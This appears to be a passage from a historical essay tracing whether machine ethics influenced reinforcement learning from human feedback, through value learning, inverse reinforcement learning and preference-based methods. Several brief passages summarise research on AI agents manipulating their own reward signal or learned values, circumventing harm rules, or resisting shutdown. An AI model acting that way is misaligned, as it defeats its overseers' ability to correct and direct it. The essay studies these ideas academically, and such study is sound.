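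The finished chapter, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012), cites the Andersons, Wallach and Allen, Guarini and McLaren. It tests proposals like theirs on an imagined "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and follows its instructions literally. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat the most pleasant experience possible, and one told to minimise human suffering could painlessly kill everyone. A rule against harming humans would not help much. If the rule were separate from the machine's goals, the machine would find a way around it. If it were one of the goals, someone would have to define "harm" and "human" exactly.

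Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected bottom-up learning from moral cases. They retold a well-known story about an army that trained a neural network to recognise tanks hidden in a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken in sunshine, so the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. They also argued that a superintelligent machine would create situations unlike any case in its training. Reward models have the same weakness, as the endless rallies in Pong showed.

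Muehlhauser and Helm themselves suggested giving a machine the values people would have if they knew more and had reflected longer. Researchers would first have to work out what people value now, although people's choices are often inconsistent. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote that preference learning "may provide a way forward" on this problem, and cited a 2010 book edited by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, both members of the German group behind preference-based policy iteration. They also described a 2004 method by Nielsen and Jensen, which treats inconsistent choices as random departures from a person's true utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, much as a reward function does for states and actions. Reward models make a similar assumption about inconsistent choices. Muehlhauser and Helm preferred a neuroscientific explanation, in which the inconsistency comes from several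 competing systems in the brain.

In this case the ideas passed from preference learning to people writing about machine ethics. The chapter might still have drawn Christiano's attention to preference learning, since he knew researchers at the institute. But the 2017 paper says it followed the basic approach of Akrour and colleagues, whom the chapter doesn't cite.

Not everyone connected with the institute wanted to adopt the name. Fox was a research associate there and had commented on Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) called it misguided to attribute moral agency and rights to all intelligent machines, or to try to make machines safe by constraining their behaviour. They wanted a science of safety engineering for building machines that maximise what humans value.

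### Value learning and Christiano's early work

Daniel Dewey, who was also thanked in that chapter, had published his own proposal earlier in 2011. In *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), he objected that a reinforcement learning agent's goal is always to maximise its expected reward, which people don't want for its own sake. He proposed "value learners", which learn from evidence about the utility function they should maximise. The designer has to specify what counts as evidence, but doesn't have to write the utility function.

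RLHF partly fits this description, since a person's comparisons are the evidence and the reward model is an estimate of what that person values. But Dewey did not specify what the evidence should be, which is the question TAMER and the preference-based methods were designed to answer. He also wanted to replace reinforcement learning, while Christiano and colleagues kept it and changed the source of the reward.

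Dewey's *Learning What to Value* has only eight references. They include Marcus Hutter's theory of ideal agents, Stephen Omohundro's work on the drives that advanced AI might have, and an essay by Yudkowsky. None of the eight comes from the literature on machine ethics, inverse reinforcement learning, or learning from human reward. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, calls Dewey's paper the main work on value learning in AI safety. If that is right, the value learning tradition in AI safety began with hardly any influence from machine ethics.

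In 2014 Christiano, Yudkowsky and four others published a paper on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. In the paper, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem lets them cooperate when each can prove that the other will. The paper is unrelated to learning from people, but it shows that Christiano was working with the institute, whose staff had reviewed machine ethics in print two years earlier, so he could easily have heard of the field.

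### The Puerto Rico conference and its research priorities

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI. Wallach attended with the philosopher James Moor, and recalls that they were the only two people there who had been active in machine ethics. They first heard the term "value alignment" at the conference. Wallach concluded that most of the AI researchers who used the term had "little or no understanding" that machine ethics existed.

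At least a few people at or around the conference knew the field. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out a research agenda that the three had drafted with input from attendees. *AI Magazine* had printed it in 2015, and it was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. Muehlhauser and others commented on the draft.

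The agenda lists machine ethics among its short-term questions of law and policy, including how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property. Another passage discusses Wallach and Allen's argument that a moral theory may require too much computing to guide a machine in an emergency. A car about to crash has no time to estimate how every possible manoeuvre would affect everyone's welfare, so it may need a simpler rule. Russell and colleagues expected that ethicists and computer scientists would have to design such rules together.

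They were more sceptical about the long term. For powerful systems that act in many areas of life, they thought it might not be practical to specify human preferences explicitly "in the style of near-future machine ethics". Their example was the law. Nobody can yet turn a whole body of law into a utility function, and a literal version would work badly anyway, because laws are written for people who will use judgement in applying them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would not solve the problem either, because a very capable agent might manipulate its own reward signal.

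Russell and colleagues therefore recommended research on systems that acquire values while they operate. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning, citing Russell's 1998 abstract and his paper with Ng. They also mentioned methods that make other assumptions about how people choose, and methods inspired by how humans acquire ethical values.

Here Russell, who helped found one of RLHF's ancestors, inverse reinforcement learning, compares it with machine ethics and recommends it as an alternative. The comparison is a little unfair, because Guarini's network learned from examples and Wallach had also hoped to imitate human moral development. More importantly, Russell had first proposed inverse reinforcement learning 17 years earlier, partly as a way to study animals. Machine ethics therefore could not have given him the method, though it may have helped him see a new use for it.

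The discussion could have influenced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell and his colleagues published the following year. Their paper also starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want, but it credits the concern to Wiener and Bostrom. The argument about computing costs had no visible influence on RLHF, whose inventors were mainly trying to save human time.

After the conference, Wallach won a grant from the Future of Life Institute for three annual workshops on values in computer systems, which he chaired with Russell and the computer scientist Bart Selman. The workshops brought together experts in AI, machine ethics, philosophy, robotics and other fields. Wallach recalled that the computer scientists knew very little about ethics and that the ethicists did not always understand the technical problems. He called the workshops groundbreaking, but he describes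 the two groups discovering these gaps in their knowledge and doesn't mention any algorithm that came out of the meetings.

### Two workshops on AI and ethics

The association that had hosted the 2005 machine ethics symposium held workshops called "AI and Ethics" in 2015 and "AI, Ethics, and Society" in Phoenix in February 2016. Researchers from the AI safety organisations presented their own work at these meetings. In 2015, for example, Max Tegmark gave a paper on friendly AI, and Nate Soares and others from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave one on machines that do not resist being switched off.

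Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presented *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), which Vishwanath and colleagues later named as an early example of reinforcement learning in machine ethics. The paper built on Dewey's proposal and examined a danger in it. An agent that is still learning its values may be able to influence what it learns, and may choose values that are easier to satisfy.

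In his example, Cake or Death, an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and thinks the two equally likely. It can bake one cake, which is worth 1 if baking is ethical, or kill three people, which is worth 3 if killing is ethical. The wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also ask someone for the right answer before it acts, and asking doesn't reduce the value of what it does next.

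An agent that judges the future by its present mixture of values will not ask, even though asking is sensible. By that mixture, a cake is worth half of 1, or 0.5, and killing is worth half of 3, or 1.5. If the agent asks, it is equally likely to end up baking or killing, so asking is worth the average, which is 1. The agent therefore kills three people without asking, because the answer might persuade it to bake a cake, which it currently values less.

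Armstrong described an "indifferent" agent that has no reason to manipulate its own learning. A year later, at the Phoenix workshop, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman pointed out that such an agent also has no reason to find out what is ethical (*Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, 2016).

They proposed treating the true ethical utility function as a hidden fact about the world. The agent's objective then stays the same throughout, and only its beliefs about that objective change. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard description of an agent that cannot see everything relevant to its decisions. Each possible hidden state *s* includes a possible answer to the ethical question. If *b*(*s*) is the probability the agent gives to that state, then the value of a plan π is

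$$V(\pi) = \sum_s b(s)\,V^{\pi}(s)$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what the plan would achieve if *s* were the truth. If the agent asks and then acts on the answer, it earns 1 if baking is ethical and 3 if killing is, which averages 2.

| Plan | Value by the agent's present mixture | Value with a fixed, hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Bake a cake | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kill three people | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1.0 | 2.0 |

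The new agent asks what is ethical. If it is told that killing is ethical, it kills three people, and by the model's standard it has acted perfectly. Abel and colleagues' list of unsolved problems included who should teach such a machine and what to do when teachers disagree.

Their other dilemma, Burning Room, is more realistic. Someone sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and the robot doesn't know whether that person cares more about the robot or the object. A short route through the fire has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. A longer route avoids the fire but takes more time, and the object has a 5% chance of burning before the robot reaches it. The robot can also ask which the person values more, for a penalty of 0.5.

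Abel and colleagues calculated that, when there is a fire, the long route is worth 5.7 whatever the person prefers, while the short route is worth 6.5 if the object matters more and −11 if the robot does. They concluded that the robot should always ask when it sees a fire. By their own figures, with no discounting, asking is best only if the robot already puts the chance that the object matters more between 62.5% and about 97%. At even odds, asking is worth the average of 5.7 and 6.5, minus 0.5 for asking, or 5.6, so taking the long route without asking is slightly better. Above about 97%, the robot might as well take the short route without asking.

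Of all the contacts before the 2017 paper, this one engages most closely with the systems machine ethicists had built. Abel and colleagues objected that MedEthEx depends on people to supply its duties and prepare its cases, and isn't part of a general system for learning and acting. They criticised Guarini's network for not explaining its answers and for being sensitive to the training cases, faults he had noticed himself. They also called him "Marcello", his first name, which suggests they did not know the field intimately. Systems based on moral logic, such as one by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, need every rule in advance and cannot handle uncertainty about what is right.

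Abel and colleagues suggested learning the hidden utility function with methods from reward learning: the probabilistic versions of inverse reinforcement learning by Ramachandran and Amir and by Ziebart and colleagues, and the method of learning from praise and punishment that Loftin, MacGlashan and others had published in 2014. Reward learning was therefore supplying methods to machine ethics. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper, later counted Abel and colleagues' article as work by the machine ethics community, although the article came from the computer science department at Brown University.

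Machine ethics may in turn have influenced work on learning from human feedback, because MacGlashan and Littman went on to co-write COACH in 2017. But COACH's algorithm has little in common with that of their earlier project. It adjusts the policy directly and has neither a hidden utility function nor a set of beliefs about one.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also reduces to a POMDP in which the right reward function is hidden. It appeared a few months after the Phoenix workshop. Russell was one of seven editors of the proceedings that contained Abel and colleagues' paper, so he had probably at least seen their model. But the Berkeley group could have arrived at theirs without it. Littman had helped to popularise POMDPs in AI in 1998, and Russell's talk of the same year was largely about problems of this kind. The new part of the Berkeley paper, a human who chooses actions in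 order to teach, is missing from Abel and colleagues' model, where the person only answers questions.

The model would not have helped Christiano and colleagues much, because their 2017 paper required a method that worked on Atari screens. Solving a POMDP exactly is impractical for all but small problems, and sometimes impossible in principle. Cake or Death has only three states, so Abel and colleagues could compare the sensible plans by hand.

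### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Four months after the Phoenix workshop, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of practical safety problems in machine learning. Christiano and Amodei both helped write it, so it is the best guide to what they were reading just before their work on human preferences.

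One of its problems, scalable oversight, leads almost directly to the 2017 paper. The problem arises when a designer can check whether a machine is doing well, for instance by asking a person, but not very often. The example is a robot that cleans an office and should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. It could ask people whether each thing belongs to them, but they would soon get tired of answering. The robot has to learn the right behaviour from a limited number of answers, as the agents in the 2017 paper did.

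*Concrete Problems* has a section on related work by other communities. It describes engineers who prove mathematically that systems such as aircraft collision avoidance are safe, and a "futurist community" that includes the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Amodei and colleagues considered the futurist community's work more philosophical than their own and not much concerned with modern machine learning. The section also covers privacy, fairness, security, misuse, transparency and policy, but it does not mention machine ethics.

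"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has 170 references, and none is by Wallach, Allen, Guarini or either of the Andersons who worked on MedEthEx. It does cite Armstrong's workshop paper, two papers by Dewey, and the research priorities of 2015. Those priorities discuss machine ethics by name, so anyone who read them closely would have come across the field. Amodei and colleagues may have thought it irrelevant to accidents, their subject. A robot that knocks over a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases isn't facing a moral dilemma. They also wanted to avoid speculation and concentrate on problems that researchers could test.

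The closest they came to machine ethics was a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who called on computer scientists to formalise Asimov's first law, that a robot must not harm humans. This was an attempt to build a moral rule into a machine several years before machine ethics had a name. But it dealt with logic-based planning programs, and *Concrete Problems* cites it as an earlier call for safety research but takes no technique from it.

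A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano's work on the paper, and the institute also paid for Wallach's workshops at about the same time. This shared funding gave researchers in the two fields more chances to meet, but it is not evidence that they exchanged methods.

### DeepMind's 2018 agenda

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written by DeepMind researchers, proposed reward modelling as a general approach to making AI systems do what their users intend. It separated learning what the user wants from learning how to achieve it. Three of its six authors, Leike, Martic and Legg, had also co-written the 2017 paper, so the 2018 paper is good evidence of how the three saw the history of their own work.

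Leike and colleagues began that history with Asimov, whose 1942 story presents three laws of robotics and shows their flaws. They then named two philosophers of AI risk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and several technical writers, including Wiener, Omohundro, and Etzioni and Weld. They credited Dewey with the first formal treatment of the problem and said that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, among others, had refined it. They did not mention the founders of machine ethics, who had used Asimov's laws as one of their standard examples of top-down ethics. For ways of learning from people, Leike and colleagues listed the technical work on demonstrations, TAMER, COACH and preferences.

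They also explained why they had left out moral questions about whose preferences an agent should follow, how it should combine different people's preferences, and when it should disobey. They called these questions obviously important but outside the scope of a technical paper about one agent and one user. They claimed that their approach is "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", provided that people can supply enough feedback.

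A method that combines many people's feedback can't be neutral, even though the same algorithm can learn from a utilitarian's judgements or a Kantian's. Somebody must choose the people and decide what to do when they disagree, as OpenAI had to for InstructGPT.

The agenda does take some ideas from the ethics workshops. It cites the 2015 paper by Soares and others on machines that accept being switched off, as an example of a problem that a good reward model should solve. It twice cites Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, who had proposed at the 2016 workshop that machines could learn human values from stories. Leike and colleagues thought that an agent might learn about bad outcomes from stories before any happened, as people do, and that existing prose and video contain a lot of information about what humans want.

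These were suggestions for extending reward modelling, made a year after the method had been shown to work. The language models that OpenAI later trained with human feedback had first learned from a huge amount of human writing, but their developers used that writing to teach them language and had started doing so before the agenda appeared.

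## What the cases share and where they differ

By 2018, reward learning and machine ethics had shared workshops, a funder and a few authors. But the lines of work that led to RLHF started from different problems and borrowed from different fields. In the findings for each line below, "shared technique" means a method that also appears in machine ethics.

| Line of work | Stated motive | Parent fields | Machine-ethics works cited | People in common | Shared technique |
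|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, 1998–2004 | Explain animal behaviour; teach machines skills | Reinforcement learning, economics, biology | None in the 1998 and 2004 papers | None known | None |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016 | Give machines the right objective | Inverse reinforcement learning, game theory, writing on AI risk | None | Russell, who chaired workshops with Wallach | A hidden objective, as in Abel and colleagues' model, but already standard in AI |
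| Learning from human reward, 2000–2017 | Let people who cannot program teach machines | Reinforcement learning, animal training, robotics | None in the main TAMER papers | MacGlashan and Littman, co-authors of COACH | Only the general idea of learning from approval |
| Preference-based reinforcement learning, 2011–2014 | Avoid numerical rewards and demonstrations | Ranking methods, reinforcement learning, robotics | None | None known | Pairwise judgements, which are older than both fields |
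| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Teach goals that people recognise but cannot write down | Preference-based and deep reinforcement learning, the study of choice | None | No author, though Christiano knew people who had reviewed the field | Pairwise judgements |
| RLHF for language models, 2019–2022 | Make models do what people intend | The 2017 paper, language modelling, search ranking | One related work, in 2022 | Askell, a philosopher | Pairwise judgements |

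The motives changed more than the citations did. Research on inverse reinforcement learning began with questions about foraging bees and later turned to human values. The papers of 2016 and 2017 cite works on AI risk, not machine ethics. If machine ethics had supplied the new purpose, its books and papers should appear in the reference lists from 2016 onwards.

COACH has the most direct personal link to machine ethics, because its co-authors MacGlashan and Littman had already written about ethical decisions. How much that link matters depends partly on how close COACH is to RLHF.

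### How close each ancestor is to RLHF

Researchers who have written histories of RLHF disagree about its nearest ancestor. Kaufmann and colleagues stress the use of comparisons and trace RLHF to the two preference-based papers of 2011. Lambert puts TAMER among the first papers with a similar approach, stressing the learned model of human judgement.

Neither history is quite neutral. Eyke Hüllermeier, who co-wrote the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues, belonged to the German group that helped found preference-based reinforcement learning. Lambert deliberately concentrates on the recent work that led to ChatGPT and is less careful about what came before. He dates COACH to about the same time as TAMER or soon after, but the first paper on COACH appeared nine years after the first on TAMER.

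Kaufmann and colleagues also set four conditions for the methods they review, and these are useful for judging how close each case is to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The agent must learn a reward model and train a policy on it. Human feedback must be the only source of information about the goal. People must give feedback interactively, and the agent must be able to continue without waiting for it.

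Christiano and colleagues' method meets all four conditions. The Paris group's method meets the first three, but its robot had to wait for the expert's ranking after each demonstration. TAMER kept acting while it learned to predict the trainer's approval, but it chose the action with the highest predicted approval and had no separate policy to train. COACH and the German group's method had no reward model. By this test the Paris method is the closest, which agrees with what Christiano and colleagues wrote about the work they drew on.

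In 2020, OpenAI's researchers began collecting comparisons in large batches, which made their version of RLHF for language models less interactive than TAMER.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning fails the test because it learns from recorded demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not behave as they would want a machine to. A driver who speeds may prefer a car that keeps to the limit. The driver can express this preference by comparing two clips, but not by driving as usual.

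Their survey also mentions Christiano's 2016 idea of "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which an agent receives feedback on only part of its experience. The 2017 method solves a problem of this kind, so Christiano may have started from his own question and found the Paris group's answer later. He may instead have known their work all along, and a reference list can't show which happened.

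### What a missing citation can prove

Papers on RLHF rarely mention inverse reinforcement learning, although Lambert and colleagues consider it highly related to reward modelling. The absence of machine ethics from these papers may likewise be weak evidence that it had no influence on RLHF.

Research on citation gives this doubt some support. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, studied influences that authors leave uncited. They counted an influence when the text shows that an author used someone else's work, directly or through a secondary source. In a series of studies, they found that authors cite only about 30% of such influences, according to Scientific American's *What's wrong with citation analysis?* *Citations versus expert opinions* (2020) quotes their conclusion that the equation "not cited=not used, is simply false".

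A rough calculation shows what this does to the evidence. Suppose someone thinks it as likely as not that machine ethics influenced a certain paper, then finds no reference to the field. If authors omit 70% of their influences, and a paper without the influence would certainly contain no reference, the probability of influence falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+1} \approx 0.41$$

One missing citation therefore proves very little. If machine ethics influenced either all of ten papers or none, ten missing citations would reduce the probability of influence to about 3%, because 0.7 to the tenth power is about 0.028. This calculation treats the papers as independent, but many of the papers on RLHF's ancestors share authors, and people who leave out a source once will probably leave it out again. The true figure would therefore be higher than 3%.

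The omission from the 2017 paper is more significant than most because the paper cites work as distantly related as a website for breeding pictures. If the chance of leaving out a real influence was only 20%, the same calculation gives 17%. The 20% is a guess, but such a broad reference list should be less likely to omit a real influence than Russell's three-page abstract.

Lack of space is a common excuse for a missing reference. *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023) points out that limits on the number of references encourage authors to cite books and reviews instead of original papers. Machine ethics had a suitable book from 2009, *Moral Machines*, so a paper short of space could have cited the field with a single reference.

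Meng and colleagues also studied discoveries so familiar that scientists mention them without citing anyone, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". They found that, on average across 343 physics topics, almost as many papers credited a discovery only in words as cited it. The theory of cosmic inflation had nearly nine times as many of these hidden citations as explicit ones. This may partly explain why later papers on RLHF omit Ng and Russell.

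Familiarity is a poor explanation for the absence of machine ethics, because the field was never that well known. Wallach thought that most of the AI researchers talking about value alignment in 2015 hardly knew it existed. Hidden citations also depend on a recognisable phrase, such as "artificial moral agent" or "functional morality". Christiano and colleagues instead use the language of AI risk when they explain their larger concern, writing of "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems".

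The acknowledged sources are better evidence of the method's origins than the omitted ones, because they account for its main parts: the comparisons, the clips and the formula. An unacknowledged debt to machine ethics is still possible, but the method can be explained without one.

A citation to machine ethics wouldn't have settled the question either. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors how much particular references had influenced their research choices. Respondents rated each reference from 1 (very minor influence) to 5 (motivated the entire project), and about 54% of the references scored 1 or 2. Bornmann and Leibel (2025), in *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, review other studies with similar findings. By some estimates, up to half of citations are perfunctory, and some authors copy references from other papers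 without reading the works.

The InstructGPT paper mentions Nahian and colleagues' "normative prior" only once, which looks like a low score on this scale. Christiano and colleagues say they follow "the same basic approach" as the Paris group, which looks like at least a 4, the score for a work that shaped a core part of the research, such as its method. These scores are an outsider's guesses. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) cites a study by Willett in which independent readers often disagreed with authors about the authors' reasons for citing a work. The explicit statement about the Paris group is therefore better evidence than any reader's inference.

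### What shared contacts can prove

Researchers also learn about ideas through conversation. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, references found early in a project were more likely to have come from a colleague or a talk than those found later. Researchers also knew these early references better and rated them as more influential. A remark at a workshop could therefore influence a paper more than several works added during writing.

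Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, avoided the problems of citation by studying co-authorship. They examined 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and sorted them by keywords into AI safety, AI ethics or a mixture. About 83% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same category, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics.

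Their figures cannot measure contact before 2017, and by "ethics" they mean mostly fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI, not moral reasoning in machines. But the figures show that a handful of people can provide most of the contact between two groups. A short list of shared contacts therefore doesn't rule out influence, because one well-placed person may be enough to pass ideas from one group to the other.

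A personal connection between the two fields does not establish influence either. MacGlashan and Littman are the clearest case, but COACH's algorithm has little in common with their earlier work on ethical decisions. If machine ethics had no visible influence on COACH, a meeting between Russell and Wallach is even weaker evidence of influence.

Co-authorship also doesn't show influence from casual reading. Christiano could have read *Moral Machines* and never mentioned it to anyone. No count of authors or references would reveal that, and the only evidence would be something distinctive in his work.

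### Common sources

The two fields could also be alike because they drew on the same older ideas. JEREMY, the Andersons' first program, resembles an agent that maximises expected reward. The Andersons took JEREMY's principle from Bentham, whom Lambert and colleagues include in their history of the reward model. That history goes back further, to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to consider both how good or bad an outcome would be and how likely it was.

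Lambert and colleagues credit Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability" with the first quantitative application of ideas about preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later proved that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average of some numerical score, called utility. The doctor who compared a cautious treatment with a drastic one was in effect revealing such a score. A researcher who knows this theorem could think of fitting a utility function to someone's choices without drawing on machine ethics.

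Learning from praise and punishment has a different source. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* traces the word "reward" to psychologists who studied animal learning, including Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner. Thorndike's law of effect holds that animals tend to repeat actions that bring satisfying results. Turing's essay on educating a "child machine" dates from 1950, and engineers had borrowed the word "reinforcement" by the 1960s. All the parts of the idea were decades old by the time Wallach imagined a robot that earned rewards for good conduct.

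Common sources explain the broad similarities well. They would not explain a shared detail found nowhere else, such as the Andersons' list of the minimum lead one action must have over another on each duty, but the algorithms behind RLHF contain no such detail.

### RLHF as bottom-up ethics

Some later writers treat these methods as a kind of machine ethics. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) divides attempts to give machines human values into top-down approaches, based on logic, and bottom-up approaches, based on machine learning. It takes the terms from Allen, Wallach and their colleagues, and gives inverse reinforcement learning as an example of a bottom-up approach. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) classes RLHF as bottom-up.

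There is a good case for classing RLHF as a bottom-up approach to machine ethics. Machine ethicists had defined that category by 2005 without RLHF in mind, and a chatbot trained on comparisons fits it. The methods also share weaknesses that ethicists find important, including a tendency to copy bad behavior. Kim and colleagues recall Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter and soon repeated racist and misogynistic remarks. Abbeel and Ng's program learned just as readily from a driver who rammed other cars.

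Kim and colleagues have a deeper objection to such learning. A machine that observes behaviour or opinions learns only facts about people, such as "Many people find deception to be unethical", and no number of these facts proves a claim about what people should do, such as "Lying is unethical". Choosing better teachers won't solve the problem, because people need an independent standard to decide which teachers are better. Kim and colleagues note that even professional ethicists' judgements are open to bias, which is also a problem for the Andersons' programs.

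They propose that people supply the ethical principles and that machine learning supply only facts. Consider a machine that plans to jump a queue whenever its owner is in a hurry. A principle of fairness might require that the plan would still work if everyone in a hurry did the same. The machine could learn from data whether it would in fact work, but it would not learn the principle that way. RLHF doesn't separate the two, because the model has to learn both what the world is like and what counts as a good response from the same comparisons.

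Kim and colleagues classify inverse reinforcement learning as bottom-up largely to explain what is wrong with it. They say only that their distinction is similar to the older one, not that the engineers took it from there. Two approaches can belong to the same category without one having come from the other.

The category is also too broad to show that a method descends from machine ethics, because it is defined by what a method does, not where it came from. If inferring preferences from behaviour makes a method bottom-up ethics, then Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaced its engines probably qualifies too, although machine ethics did not yet exist.

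*Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a paper by Vishwanath and Slavkovik for a 2025 Norwegian symposium, goes further in finding a moral theory in RLHF. It describes RLHF as a way to collect an "overlapping consensus", a term from political philosophy for principles that people with different moral views can all accept. That description overstates what the usual algorithm does. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the first answer a lead of about 0.41 points, and training then makes the majority's choice more likely. The minority may have serious reasons to reject that answer, but the reward model records only how many people chose it.

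### Aims and vocabulary

Machine ethics might still have influenced what alignment researchers wanted to achieve, even if it contributed nothing to their algorithms. This influence is harder to test for, because an aim is less distinctive than an equation. Machine ethicists had argued since about 2000 that computers would have to take human values into account, and by 2015 Russell was discussing their work in print. They may have helped make the subject respectable among AI researchers.

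Alignment researchers usually explain their aims differently, starting with Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with the wrong purpose. Vishwanath and Slavkovik therefore date alignment decades before machine ethics. That is a little misleading, since Wiener's essay did not start a research field and most technical work called alignment is more recent than *Moral Machines*. But the essay does show that researchers could have found the concern outside machine ethics.

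The aims also differ. According to Vishwanath and Slavkovik, machine ethicists try to build ethical theories into machines, while alignment researchers try to make machines behave as people intend. They call alignment's connection with ethics "rather weak" and suggest that its researchers avoid ethical theories because philosophers do not agree on one. Machine ethics may therefore have influenced alignment somewhat, as an approach to avoid. Russell and his co-authors used it this way in their research priorities. DeepMind's researchers later left the choice of ethical theory outside their agenda, but they could have learned about philosophers' disagreements from almost any introduction to ethics.

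Vocabulary is easier to trace. "Reward" came from psychology and "utility" from economics and philosophy. "Value" is more confusing because, as Lambert notes, it has two meanings in writing on RLHF. In reinforcement learning it is a number, the expected return. In discussions of alignment it usually means a moral principle or something people care about. Kim and colleagues divide the second meaning into what people happen to prefer and what they could defend as right. Writers can switch between these meanings without saying so, which makes RLHF sound closer to moral philosophy than its mathematics is.

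"Top-down" and "bottom-up", the best-known terms in machine ethics, did not become standard in RLHF. "Value alignment" came into machine ethics from outside. Wallach first heard the term in 2015, at the conference in Puerto Rico. In 2021, Kim and colleagues used it for all attempts to give machines moral intelligence, and the first work they listed was Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines*.
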